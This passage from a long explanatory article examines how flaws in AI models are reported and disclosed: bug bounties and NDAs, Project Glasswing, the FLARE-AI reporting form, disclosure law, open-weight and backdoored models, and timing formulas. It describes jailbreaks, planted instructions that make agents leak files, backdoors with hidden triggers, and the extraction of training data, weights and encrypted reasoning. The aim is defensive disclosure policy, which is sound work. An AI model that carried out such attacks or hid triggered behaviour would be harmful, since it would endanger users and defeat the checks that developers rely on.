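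It is unknown how many researchers the NDAs put off. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite critical comments on the technology forum Hacker News, including one from a person in the field who found an NDA "a lot to ask". They also say that many jailbreakers publish on X instead. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, has asked why anyone would sign an NDA to tell an organisation what is wrong with it, especially if they may not get paid. These complaints are plausible, but they come from people who noticed the terms and objected. A count of applicants who withdrew after seeing the NDA would be better evidence, but only the developers could supply it.

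A report can reach the developer and still go unanswered. Understaffing is one possible cause. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest another, citing a 2024 warning from legal scholars that a company may avoid recording a risk because the record could later help someone prove negligence. That would give a developer some reason to leave an unsolicited jailbreak report unread. Barton-Cooper and Gleave show that developers care about liability, but not that any developer has ignored a report because of it. When a developer does respond, it may disagree with the researcher about how severe the flaw is.

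### Project Glasswing

Contract terms can also limit what AI companies' customers may say about flaws in other people's software. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to an unreleased model, Mythos, for defensive security work. The agreements required participants to keep their findings confidential, but they could still repair their own products. By 21 April, Mozilla had patched 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos found in the Firefox browser.

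The difficulty arose with software that many organisations share. American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings* noted that JPMorganChase was the only bank among the named launch partners, and that smaller banks running the same systems depended on partners like it for warnings. Congressman Josh Gottheimer gave a similar example in a letter to Anthropic, of a large organisation with access to Mythos warning smaller hospitals and utilities.

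Anthropic relaxed the agreements in May, about six weeks after the launch. According to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*, the company said participants had asked for confidentiality early on. That is believable, since few companies would want others discussing unpatched holes in their systems. Participants may now share findings with other firms' security teams, government agencies, industry bodies, open-source maintainers, journalists and the public, provided they follow responsible disclosure.

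The inclusion of open-source maintainers suggests that the original agreements did not clearly allow participants to notify even the people who could fix the software. American Banker reported that Anthropic had told its partners about the change in the days before Gottheimer released his letter, so the letter probably did not cause it, although criticism had been building. Gottheimer also asked OpenAI to make the same change to Trusted Access for Cyber, its invitation-only programme for security researchers.

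### FLARE-AI

In mid-2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and four other universities released FLARE-AI, which is meant to let someone who finds a flaw send one report to everyone who needs it. It builds on *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and others that called for standard flaw reports, legal protection for outside researchers, and a shared way to distribute reports among developers. FLARE-AI implements the standard reports and the shared distribution. It also adopts the paper's broad definition of a flaw, so finders don't have to work out whether theirs is in scope.

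A survey of 12 systems for reporting flaws compared the forms that people have to fill in. These range from seven fields on OpenAI's security bounty form to 53 on the form for MITRE ATLAS, a project that catalogues attacks on AI systems. Only three of the reporting systems accept anonymous reports. Nine allow public disclosure, and eight coordinate with other organisations.

The forms also tend to omit the information recipients most need. Developers want to know the model version, how the finder accessed the model and, because local law may matter, where the finder is located. Most forms have a field only for the model's name or leave the rest to a free-text box. Recipients also want to know whether the finder has published the flaw or is about to, since that determines how urgent the repair is, but only CERT/CC and Google's vulnerability programme ask this on their forms.

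FLARE-AI begins with three yes-or-no questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intentions use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

The form's first two questions determine which questions come next, so a finder reporting an accidental failure does not have to describe an attacker. If the answer to the third question is yes, the form stops and directs the finder to the appropriate authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. Other finders must complete six fields and can complete up to 30.

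The finder can then download the report and send it personally, in which case FLARE-AI keeps no copy. Or they can choose recipients from a list of dozens of developers, government agencies, incident databases and coordinators. The software suggests recipients based on which models the report names, and sends the report through the recipients' own systems or official email addresses. It writes the report in a machine-readable format, so recipients can load it into their existing tools without retyping it. The list includes CERT/CC, which can coordinate disclosure of flaws that affect several companies, as it does for shared software.

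There is still little evidence that FLARE-AI works. Its designers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. In some sessions, security researchers used early versions to report real flaws they had already found. They came across ambiguous terms and questions with no "unknown" option, and the designers fixed both problems. The sessions show that people can complete the form, but the team has not yet measured whether it leads more people to report flaws or developers to fix them sooner.

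A better form also wouldn't remove two of the obstacles. An unresponsive company can ignore an email from FLARE-AI as easily as one from the researcher. A researcher who has signed a bounty's NDA may not be allowed to send the report to other developers through FLARE-AI, so they would need to use it before joining the bounty and might lose the reward by doing so.

### A clearinghouse or a government office

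Barton-Cooper and Gleave think a third party should take over much of the process. Their proposed clearinghouse would accept jailbreaks year-round from researchers whose identity it had checked, grade each jailbreak on a published scale, and tell every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After a limited embargo, the clearinghouse would help the researcher publish, pay them from a fund supplied by the developers, and release statistics on how long each developer took to fix its models.

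A clearinghouse would let a researcher with three companies to warn file a single report, and someone other than the model's owner would grade the flaw and set the timetable. It would also hold a collection of working jailbreaks that attackers would want to steal. Longpre and colleagues identify the same risk in any central store of unpatched flaws, which is partly why FLARE-AI does not keep the reports. A clearinghouse that reproduces and grades jailbreaks could hardly avoid keeping them. It would also not be fully independent, because it would depend on the developers for money and cooperation.

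0DIN, a bounty program run by Mozilla, already buys jailbreaks for any company's models. In *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11*, 0DIN reported that it held 11 jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 before the one that led to the model's suspension became public. This suggests that a third party can attract plenty of reports, although 0DIN is also advertising its services.

Developers have made some attempts to warn one another directly. Anthropic's early statement *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* described a pilot in which AI labs would tell each other about significant risks and ways to reduce them. The Frontier Model Forum has since arranged an information-sharing agreement among its members. Outsiders can't tell how much the members use it, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish this information. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers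 share the reports they receive with competitors.

A second proposal, CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), would give the central role to the US government. It recommends a standing process run by the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the government. The two bodies would receive reports of new jailbreaks, reproduce them, test them on other companies' models, assess the risk and authorise publication. They would also meet developers monthly to discuss whether attackers or defenders had the advantage.

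The Fable 5 episode is a good argument for the middle steps. The government restricted the model while the flaw's severity was still in dispute. Anthropic compared it with other models only afterwards, during two weeks of work with the government, Amazon and others. *Redeploying Fable 5* reports that every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the vulnerability. A standing office could have run that comparison before the government restricted the model.

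The last step, authorising publication, is the weakest part of the CNAS plan. In ordinary coordinated disclosure, a finder needs nobody's permission to publish once the deadline has passed. Under this plan, the NSA would share the decision. It is an intelligence agency that breaks into foreign systems, so it has its own uses for an effective attack. Developers might also become less willing to invite reports if a report could lead to an order restricting their product. The process would be more attractive if it advised on publication within a set time limit instead of authorising it.

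Britain has relied on cooperation so far. Its AI Security Institute tests models for developers before release, and in April 2026 it found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. In September 2025 the institute and the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cybersecurity agency, supported extending disclosure programmes and bounties to safeguard bypasses. They also cautioned that a programme alone does not make a model safe and that sorting reports takes considerable work. This approach avoids creating a new gatekeeper, but companies remain free to have no disclosure programme.

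### What the law requires

Researchers also have to consider whether testing a model could get them sued or prosecuted. Probing a model for harmful answers usually breaks the developer's usage rules, even if the researcher means to report the result. A safe harbour is a developer's promise not to take action against people who test its systems in good faith.

HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* is a model text that companies can adopt. A company that adopts it exempts good-faith research from any usage rules that would interfere with it, and promises not to sue or report researchers, even for getting around technical protections. If someone else takes a researcher to court, the company will make it known that the research was in good faith. The statement covers flaws in any AI system the company controls, so it applies to jailbreaks and bias as well as vulnerabilities.

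One company's promise does not bind other companies. A researcher who tests whether an agent can be hijacked through a third party's website also needs that party's permission. OpenAI tells people testing connections to outside tools to follow the outside companies' terms.

Anthropic's safe harbour is narrower than HackerOne's. Anthropic promises not to take legal action against anyone who, in its "sole determination", made a good-faith effort to follow the policy, but it does not rule out closing the researcher's account. The policy excludes jailbreaks, so the promise may not cover them. Anthropic also requires reports to be "unconditional", and OpenAI uses a similar word for reports of security incidents, presumably to prevent extortion in both cases. But a researcher who follows Project Zero's practice of stating a publication date in the first message might reasonably wonder whether the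 deadline counts as a condition.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law on computer crime, prohibits access to a computer without authorisation and lets injured companies sue. The Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren v. United States* made it harder to treat a mere breach of usage rules as a crime. In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy does not stop companies from suing, and because it refers to security flaws, it may not protect somebody testing for jailbreaks or bias.

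Newer reporting laws mostly apply to the companies that make or provide the systems. Since September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of products with digital elements to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in a product, and to send a fuller notification within 72 hours. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. In the United States, California's SB 53 gives large AI developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents, and New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours when it takes effect in January 2027.

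These duties generally begin once attackers are using a flaw or a serious incident has occurred, so a privately reported jailbreak that nobody has misused would not normally trigger them. None of these laws requires the developer to reply to the researcher who reported the flaw. The Cyber Resilience Act comes closest, because from December 2027 it will require makers to have and enforce a coordinated disclosure policy. However, it applies to products sold in the EU and does not cover every hosted model.

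None of these laws gives outside researchers a general duty to report. The Cyber Resilience Act and SB 53 both let members of the public report to the authorities. Other laws restrict how researchers test (such as computer-crime law) and what they keep (such as the ban on possessing child sexual abuse material).

One exception will apply to companies that both find flaws and make products. From December 2027, a maker that discovers a vulnerability in a component of its own product, including an open-source component, will have to report it to whoever maintains the component. An AI company that sells software in the EU could therefore be legally required to tell a maintainer about a flaw its model found, but only if the company's own product contains the faulty component.

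## Flaws in model weights and flaws shared by several models

Coordinated disclosure works when the owner of the faulty software can fix it and deliver the fix to users. An AI company that hosts its own model can often respond to a reported flaw within weeks, although it may block one method of attack and leave the underlying weakness in place. If people have downloaded the weights, the developer cannot fix their copies. One flaw can also affect several companies' models, and each company may fix it at a different time or never.

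### Where the fault lies

A fault in an AI system may be in the code that loads the weights, in the product around the model, or in the behaviour the model has learned. The finder needs to know which, because that determines who can fix the fault and how.

Bugs in the code that loads model weights fit ordinary disclosure best, because the finder can report them to the code's maintainers, who issue a patch. Developers can also avoid the most dangerous ones by changing the file format. Safetensors, a format from the model-hosting company Hugging Face, stores weights as plain data, with no place for executable code.

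The patch still has to reach the projects that use the code. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (2025) looked at 52 language-model projects and found proposed code changes related to vulnerabilities in only nine. The median update came 11 days after a fixed package was released. The other 43 projects may have updated another way, but a finder can't assume they did.

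Developers can patch the software around a model, including the chat window, the programming interface (API) and any connections to other services, though not always completely. ChatGPT, for example, used to load images from any web address, which let an attacker who had planted an instruction extract the user's data. By December 2023, OpenAI had begun checking whether each image was safe to load (Willison, 2023). Willison found this fix a bit weird because OpenAI could have simply blocked images from outside addresses.

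Flaws in learned behaviour are the hardest to repair. Cattell and colleagues note that a repair may require retraining the model, changing its architecture or even redefining its purpose. Retraining can also introduce new faults. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) compared the security of code written by successive versions of models. For three Chinese developers, Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot, the gap between working code and secure code widened in the middle versions before narrowing in the newest. The paper also cites evidence that extra training to resist jailbreaks can make a model less reliable at classification tasks. A finder therefore has reason to retest each new version, even after the developer has fixed the flaw.

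A quicker option for a company that hosts its model is to put a classifier in front of it. A classifier is a smaller program trained to recognise and block certain requests or answers. The weights stay the same, so the model could still produce the harmful answer if a request got past the classifier.

### How quickly and completely hosted fixes work

The classifier that Anthropic added to Claude Fable 5 after Amazon's report gives a rough idea of how long such a fix takes and how it affects users. Anthropic trained it during the two-week suspension, which also included talks with the government, so the engineering may have taken less time. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*, the new classifier flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before. Anthropic sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, an older and weaker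 model, so users still get an answer.

Two weeks is fast compared with ordinary software. The Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys vulnerabilities and reports them to the software's owners, gives the owners 120 days to fix them. *SoK* (2026) examined 1,417 of its advisories and found that the median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. However, a software patch usually removes the flaw, while Anthropic's classifier blocked one technique. Anthropic also had an unusually strong reason to hurry, because Fable 5 was off the market at the time.

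A recent flaw in the products of three companies had a more complete fix. Leading models write out their reasoning before they answer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hide most of this reasoning from customers, partly to stop competitors from training on it. They send it to the customer's computer as an encrypted block, which the computer returns with the next request. In May 2026, the cryptographer Matthew Green described weaknesses in this arrangement in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, a post on his blog, Cryptography Engineering. The companies had not tied each block to the conversation it came from.

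Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) showed in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* that they could give a block from one of a company's more capable models to a weaker one, which had poorer safeguards and would reveal the contents. This did not work on blocks from Claude Fable 5, because Anthropic's other models did not accept them. The method also worked on other people's blocks. The team decoded 315,320 from logs that users had posted publicly, and found 62 API keys and 33 passwords belonging to real users. Those users could not have removed the secrets, because they couldn't read the blocks.

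All three companies acknowledged the team's report, and the attack then stopped working. Panfilov and colleagues say the companies largely solved the problem by making each block valid only in its original conversation and with its original model. This required no retraining, because the fault was in the product, not the weights. The fix doesn't protect passwords that attackers had already decoded, so the researchers advise users to treat secrets in shared logs as stolen.

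The fix also closed only one route to the hidden reasoning. *EchoCoT* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found another through the API. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) showed that a competitor may not need the exact text. The companies give customers summaries of the reasoning, and a weak model can expand these into rough reconstructions. After further training, a model taught on the reconstructions improved about as much as one taught on the originals. A company could prevent this only by giving customers less information, which would make the product less useful.

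Even for a hosted model, the developer may have to fix more than one service. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, November 2023) revealed that a simple prompt to repeat a word could make ChatGPT reproduce text from its training data, including personal details. In The Decoder's *Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data*, a reporter wrote that he then tried the prompt on OpenAI's own API and got no leaked text. On Microsoft's Azure cloud, which also offered the model, he still got random text after the repeated word, but couldn't confirm that it was training data. Even so, a finder should ask the developer which hosts have the fix, and test them separately if possible.

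### Open-weight models

When the US government ordered restrictions on Fable 5, Anthropic removed access for every user. The developer of an open-weight model cannot withdraw a released model this way, because copies are stored on laptops, company servers and other websites, and the developer usually has no list of who holds them. Even if the developer publishes corrected weights, an attacker can keep using the old version.

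The flaw can also spread to models with other names. Developers often fine-tune open-weight models, which means training them a little further for a particular use, and this may leave most of what a model has learned intact. Further training can also hide a fault without removing it, as happened with ChatGPT, although its weights are not public. After its chat training, ChatGPT appeared to reveal almost no memorised text, but Nasr and colleagues found a prompt that made it do so about 150 times as often as normal.

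Fine-tuning can also introduce flaws that the original model did not have. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* cites a finding that training on harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards, some more than others. A finder who reports a flaw in a fine-tuned model therefore needs to test the original too, to learn whether its publisher or whoever did the fine-tuning is responsible.

Although nobody can recall the copies, several groups can still do something useful with a report:

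- The publisher can correct the next version and put a warning on the model's download page.
- Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can add their own warning, or remove the files if they are dangerous. Removal stops new downloads from that site but does not affect existing copies.
- Makers of inference software, the programs people use to run a model on their own machines, can patch loading bugs and sometimes add a filter. They can do little about most learned behaviour.
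- Deployers, who build products on the model, can add a filter, switch to another model, or limit the data and tools that the model can reach.

Deployers can often do the most about a flaw in a model, but they are the hardest to find. *Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models* (2023) describes an attack on products that other companies build on language models, including open ones. The researchers concluded that there were too many of these companies to contact, so they treated the paper as the disclosure. For an open-weight model, a public warning may be the only way to reach most of the people who need to act.

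The usefulness of a warning depends on the flaw. If a planted instruction can make agents built on the model leak files, deployers can protect their customers by restricting what the agents may read. A new jailbreak of an open-weight model is of little use to someone who has the weights, because they can fine-tune the safeguards away. It matters more to a company that offers the model to the public as a service and relies on its safeguards.

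### When the publisher may be the attacker

An attacker can also tamper with a model's weights. A backdoored model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase, and then does what the attacker trained it to do. It might write insecure code or approve a fraudulent payment. Nobody can find the backdoor by reading the weights, and ordinary tests will miss it unless they include the trigger.

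If a stranger has uploaded a tampered copy of a well-known model, the model's real publisher is a good contact. The publisher can confirm that the files differ from its own by comparing hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from the files' contents. This comparison won't reveal a backdoor that the publisher planted itself, because the hashes will match.

In that case, notifying the publisher privately would be a mistake, because it could delete the files, upload them again under another name, or use the backdoor while it still works. The finder should keep a copy of the weights and first contact the hosting site and a coordinator such as CERT/CC. Sites that distribute ordinary software packages already handle malicious uploads in much the same way. A long embargo also makes little sense, because nobody is writing a fix. Users need to stop running the model, which they can do as soon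 as they hear about the backdoor.

A finder often can't tell a deliberate backdoor from an accidental fault, and publicly accusing an innocent publisher could do serious harm. It is safer to describe the trigger and the behaviour to the hosting site, and leave the question of intent until somebody has evidence about how the publisher trained the model.

### Why models share flaws

A method that works on one company's model sometimes works on others, which researchers call transfer. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, developed jailbreaks on small open-weight models and tried them on hosted ones. The jailbreaks succeeded up to 84% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% on Google's PaLM-2 and only 2.1% on Anthropic's Claude. These models are long obsolete, but the uneven results show that a finder can't assume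 a shared flaw is equally serious in every model. The finder needs to test each model before telling its developer that it is affected.

Models may share flaws because developers train on similar text, or because some models are trained on the output of others. Vicuna, one of the small models in the experiment, was trained on ChatGPT's answers, and Zou and colleagues hypothesized that this may be why the jailbreaks worked so well on OpenAI's models. They suggested testing the hypothesis with models trained on Claude's answers.

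Shared training data can produce a flaw that no single developer can correct. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) tested ten models and found that they often recommend old versions of software libraries with known vulnerabilities. Old versions appear more often in the training data, and people have had longer to find flaws in them. Switching models does not help, because all ten show the same pattern. The study recommends fixing the problem in the tools that choose which version to install. The finder of such a flaw should therefore contact the makers of those tools as well as the AI developers.

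Companies that make the same design choice can also end up with the same flaw, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did with encrypted reasoning. Each could fix its product independently, but the first to publicly explain its fix might have shown attackers what to try on the other two.

### How three early papers handled notice

Three papers from 2023 and 2024 show how researchers first applied software disclosure customs to language models. Zou's team shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing in July 2023, but did not say how long it had waited. It expected the printed examples to stop working, but doubted that anyone could adequately solve the underlying problem. The team left the full prompts out of the paper to limit harm, though it released the code for producing them. It justified the release by saying that the method was simple, resembled published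 work, and would be within reach of any dedicated team.

Nasr's team followed a stricter timetable. One of its members noticed ChatGPT's odd behaviour on 11 July 2023, and by 31 July the team realised that the output contained training data. The researchers sent OpenAI a draft on 30 August and published on 28 November, 90 days later. They also sent drafts to the creators of the open models they had studied, including LLaMA, Falcon and Mistral. When 404 Media tried the prompt for its article *Google Researchers' Attack Convinces ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data*, ChatGPT refused it.

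The researchers did not regard this as a full fix. In *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, they distinguish an exploit, which is a particular attack, from the vulnerability it uses. Blocking their prompt stopped the exploit, but ChatGPT still had the memorised text, and a completely different prompt might have extracted it. A finder and developer may therefore disagree about whether a flaw has been fixed, which matters for any rule that lets the finder publish "after the fix".

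*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes a product flaw that let the team recover one layer of a hosted model's weights by combining two features of the API. This cost less than $20 for two of OpenAI's smaller models. The team got OpenAI's permission before extracting the weights and deleted them afterwards. It also agreed not to publish the size of GPT-3.5, which it had worked out by the same method.

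In December 2023, the team notified every service it knew to be vulnerable, along with several that were not, in case a variant of the attack worked on them. After 90 days, Google changed its API, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. The team published its findings later that month. Both companies restricted using the two features together, which made the attack much more expensive but not impossible. Anthropic had never offered one of the features, so it had nothing to fix.

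Researchers still follow this pattern, with some changes. In 2026, Panfilov's team told the three developers, Microsoft and Hugging Face about the encrypted reasoning flaw, and alerted the sites that held affected logs. The team ran its tests in early July and published in August, once the attack had stopped working, so it did not wait the standard 90 days. Javaheri and colleagues notified Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and say that all three approved publication. Custom does not require such approval, and requiring it would be a bad rule if it let one developer veto a paper about several.

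### Whether software customs suit AI

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) questioned whether AI researchers should borrow software security's disclosure customs at all. In 2019, OpenAI had delayed releasing the full weights of GPT-2, an early language model, and called this an experiment in responsible disclosure. Its critics also used arguments from software security. Shevlane and Dafoe thought both sides had taken the comparison between AI research and software security for granted.

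One argument is that publication gives attackers and defenders the same knowledge, so its effect depends on which group can use that knowledge better. Attackers gain little if they would have discovered the method anyway or lack the skill to use it. Defenders gain a lot if an effective fix exists and is easy to distribute. Software vulnerabilities usually meet both conditions, since the software's owner can often write a patch within weeks and send it to users over the internet.

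In other fields, flaws can be harder to fix. In 2003, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace master-key systems in buildings all over the world, at great expense. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that misuse of AI often resembles this case. Criminals had recently used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, and no patch can remove people's habit of trusting a familiar voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would reduce security in "a significant fraction of cases".

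Their main subject is the misuse of AI research, and they mention flaws in AI models only in an appendix. The argument leads to different conclusions about model flaws in different systems. A flaw in a hosted product is close to the software case, because one change can protect everybody. Existing copies of an open-weight model are more like the locks. A jailbreak of a hosted model falls in between, since the developer can block the published version quickly but attackers may learn enough from it to devise another.

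The best reply is that people who know about a flaw can protect themselves without a fix. Nasr's team wanted its paper to warn companies against using language models for privacy-sensitive work without extreme safeguards. A hospital that has not yet chosen a model can easily act on that warning, even if nobody ever repairs the model. Shevlane and Dafoe count warning people as a benefit of publication, but the benefit is probably larger for model flaws than for the misuses they had in mind, because a company can decline to deploy a faulty model much more easily than society can stop trusting voices that might be faked.

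Secrecy may also fail. In early August 2023, less than a month after Nasr's team first noticed ChatGPT's behaviour, several other researchers discovered the same exploit, but they didn't realise that the output was training data, so attackers could still learn something new from the paper. Zou's team justified publishing partly by pointing to similar published work. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this reasoning because every researcher in a field could use it to excuse the next publication. They would rather each researcher asked what rule the whole field should follow.

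The encrypted reasoning case supports the reply more strongly. By Green's account, the companies acknowledged no security implications when he reported the weakness. Panfilov's team then built on his work and demonstrated the theft of real passwords, after which the companies fixed the weakness. Without Green's public post, the fix might have come much later. But attackers could also read the post, and they had weeks to use it before the fix.

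The reply is therefore convincing when the people at risk can act on a warning, as the deployers of a model often can. It is much weaker when the harm falls on outsiders, such as the victims of a weapon that someone built with a model's help. They had no say in which model the attacker used, and they could not act on a warning. For such flaws, Shevlane and Dafoe's caution is a good reason to withhold the method.

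### Choosing a date when one model will never be fixed

Suppose a finder discovers a planted instruction that makes agents leak their users' files, and it works on three companies' models. The finder reports it to all three developers on day 0. Hosted model A's developer blocks it on day 2, and hosted model B's on day 10. Model C is open-weight, so its developer can correct the next version, but existing copies will always have the flaw. If the finder had promised to publish only after everyone had fixed it, they could never publish.

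The table compares some possible dates for publishing the method. It assumes that C's deployers hear nothing until the finder warns them publicly.

| Method published | Hosted model A | Hosted model B | Existing copies of C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Day 0 | Exposed for 2 days | Exposed for 10 days | Deployers get no head start |
| Day 2 | Fixed | Exposed for 8 days | Deployers get no head start |
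| Day 10 | Fixed | Fixed | Deployers get no head start |
| Day 40, with a public warning on day 10 | Fixed | Fixed | Deployers get 30 days to restrict their agents |
| Day 90, with no earlier warning | Fixed | Fixed | Deployers get no head start |
| Never, and no warning | Fixed | Fixed | Deployers may learn of the flaw only from an attack |

A's developer might prefer to publish on day 2, when it could announce that it was the first to find a solution. But even a short note about what A now blocks might help an attacker target B, so A's developer should publish nothing until day 10. It could also share its fix with B's developer, which might then fix B sooner.

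After day 10, further silence helps A and B little unless their developers are using the time to block variants. C's deployers don't benefit at all, because they can't prepare for a flaw they haven't heard of. Waiting silently until day 90 only gives attackers another 80 days to discover the flaw. The best choice in the table is to issue a warning on day 10 that names the affected versions and suggests precautions, then publish the method on a date announced in advance. The warning has to be vague enough not to reveal the method, and the 30-day gap is only an illustration.

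The answer changes if the flaw is a jailbreak that produces instructions for a weapon. Deployers of C can protect their own services, but they can't stop an attacker who runs a private copy of the model. Publishing the full method on day 40 would help few defenders and might help attackers find a variant that works on A or B. The finder could still issue the warning on day 10 and leave the method out of the later account.

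## How long a finder should wait before publishing

In the example of the three models, day 10 was a sensible date for a public warning because both hosted models had fixes by then. The finder of an ordinary software flaw usually has to choose a date before knowing when the fix will arrive. Large AI companies now face this choice often, because their models find many flaws in other people's software. In November 2026, Google and Anthropic decided to give owners less time, while OpenAI sets no fixed time.

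How long a finder should wait depends on how soon the system's owner can deliver a fix, how soon an attacker would find the flaw without help, how much danger publication adds, and whether a deadline makes the fix arrive sooner.

### A formula for the wait

Suppose a single attacker is searching for the flaw. On any day when the search has not yet succeeded, it has the same small chance of succeeding, at a rate of r per day. The fix arrives on day D. By day t, the chance that the attacker has the flaw is 1 − e^(−rt). Summing that chance from day 0 to day D gives the expected number of days on which the attacker holds the flaw in secret while users have no fix:

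D − (1 − e^(−rD)) / r

The rates below are made up to illustrate the formula. If the attacker has a 50% chance of finding the flaw within a year, r is about 0.0019. If the finder withholds the details until a fix on day 30, the expected exposure is about 0.84 days. Publishing them on day 0 would expose users for all 30 days, so waiting is far safer. But if the attacker needs only five days on average (r = 0.2), the expected exposure with waiting is about 25 days, and publishing on day 0 adds only five more.

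The table gives the expected days of exposure for slower fixes too.

| Fix arrives | Attacker has a 50% chance per year | Attacker needs 30 days on average | Attacker needs 5 days on average | Details published on day 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Day 30 | 0.8 | 11 | 25 | 30 |
| Day 60 | 3.3 | 34 | 55 | 60 |
| Day 90 | 7.3 | 61 | 85 | 90 |

As long as rediscovery is rare, exposure grows roughly with the square of the time to the fix, so a faster fix helps more than it might seem. With the slow attacker, for example, a fix that takes three times as long leaves users exposed for almost nine times as long.

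Publishing at once can still be better if it speeds up the fix. Against the five-day attacker, it is better if the fix arrives before day 25 instead of on day 30. Against the slow attacker, the fix would have to arrive within about 20 hours. The operator of a hosted service can sometimes do that by switching off a feature, but the owner of software that runs on other people's machines rarely can.

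The result also changes if users can protect themselves once they know about the flaw. If a sixth of them immediately turned off the affected feature, publishing on day 0 would work as well as waiting against the five-day attacker. Against the slow attacker, about 97% would have to turn it off.

The same arithmetic applies to a missed deadline. Suppose the finder publishes on day 30 and the fix arrives on day 40. Publication raises the expected exposure to the slow attacker from 1.5 days to 10.8. It makes almost no difference with the fast attacker, who has a 99.8% chance of already having the flaw by day 30.

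This formula favors early publication too much, because it counts only one attacker and publication informs all of them. Suppose there are 100 capable attackers, each of whom would need 500 days on average to find the flaw alone. The first of them still finds it after about five days. But over 30 days of secrecy, the group knows about the flaw for a total of only about 88 attacker-days, compared with 3,000 if the finder publishes on day 0. That is a ratio of 34 to 1, where the one-attacker formula gave a near tie (25 days against 30). A finder who learns that somebody else is likely to find the flaw within days should therefore also ask how many others will.

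The 34-to-1 ratio has its own problems. Most of the 100 attackers might never use the flaw, and one well-resourced intelligence agency could do more harm than the rest together. Attacks are also easier to notice once a flaw is public, because security companies can watch for attempts to exploit it.

The formula leaves out several other things. An attacker may have had the flaw before the finder did, in which case secrecy only hides the danger from users. Many users install a fix weeks after it comes out. The rate is also unlikely to stay constant, because a new AI model can make a flaw easier for everyone to find on the day it is released. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) notes that time to prepare may run short if attackers' AI tools are close behind the models that find the flaws. A company that finds a flaw with an unreleased model therefore has a head start of uncertain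 length, and would want the fix in place before it ends.

### How often other people find the same flaw

Two well-known studies from 2017 estimated fairly low rates of rediscovery. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, examined more than 200 secret exploits and estimated that outsiders discover and disclose about 5.7% of the underlying flaws within a year. *Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, examined thousands of flaws in software such as the Chrome browser and Android, and estimated that 15% to 20% are rediscovered within a year.

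The two estimates probably differ partly because they counted different flaws. RAND's exploits had already stayed secret long enough to be useful, while *Taking Stock* used flaws that researchers had reported in heavily examined software. Both estimates also miss attackers who found a flaw and told nobody. Still, at these rates the formula gives an expected exposure of 0.6 to 2.4 days for a fix on day 90, which helps explain why a 90-day window once seemed to carry little risk.

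Evidence from 2026 suggests faster rediscovery but does not include a comparable yearly rate. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports more rediscovery as AI models improve, but gives no figure for the increase.

*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva et al., 2026) measured how well cheap AI models can find flaws that a more elaborate AI system has already found. The researchers work for AISLE, which sells such a system, and they used 95 of its published discoveries in eight open-source projects. Ten cheap models each scanned the old code four times. For each flaw, the models received the one to seven files to examine, but no description of the flaw. A finding counted only if it identified the same code path, cause, attack condition and consequence.

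The best model, GPT-5.6 luna, found 65 of the 95 flaws, and the weakest found 38. Different models missed different flaws, so scanning with several models found more than scanning repeatedly with one. Twelve scans spread over three inexpensive models found 70 flaws for $66.

A second experiment was much less successful. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (David and Gervais, 2026) tested three models on six flaws linked to Anthropic's Mythos model, in the operating systems OpenBSD, FreeBSD and Linux and the video software FFmpeg. Each model got the right files and three attempts at each flaw. Only six of the 54 attempts found the intended flaw, and five of those were by GPT-5.5. The models often settled early on other suspicious code in the same file.

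One of the low scores may be misleading, because the test may have used a much older version of the Anthropic model than the paper reports. The paper calls the model Claude Opus 4.7, but the identifier it lists dates from May 2025.

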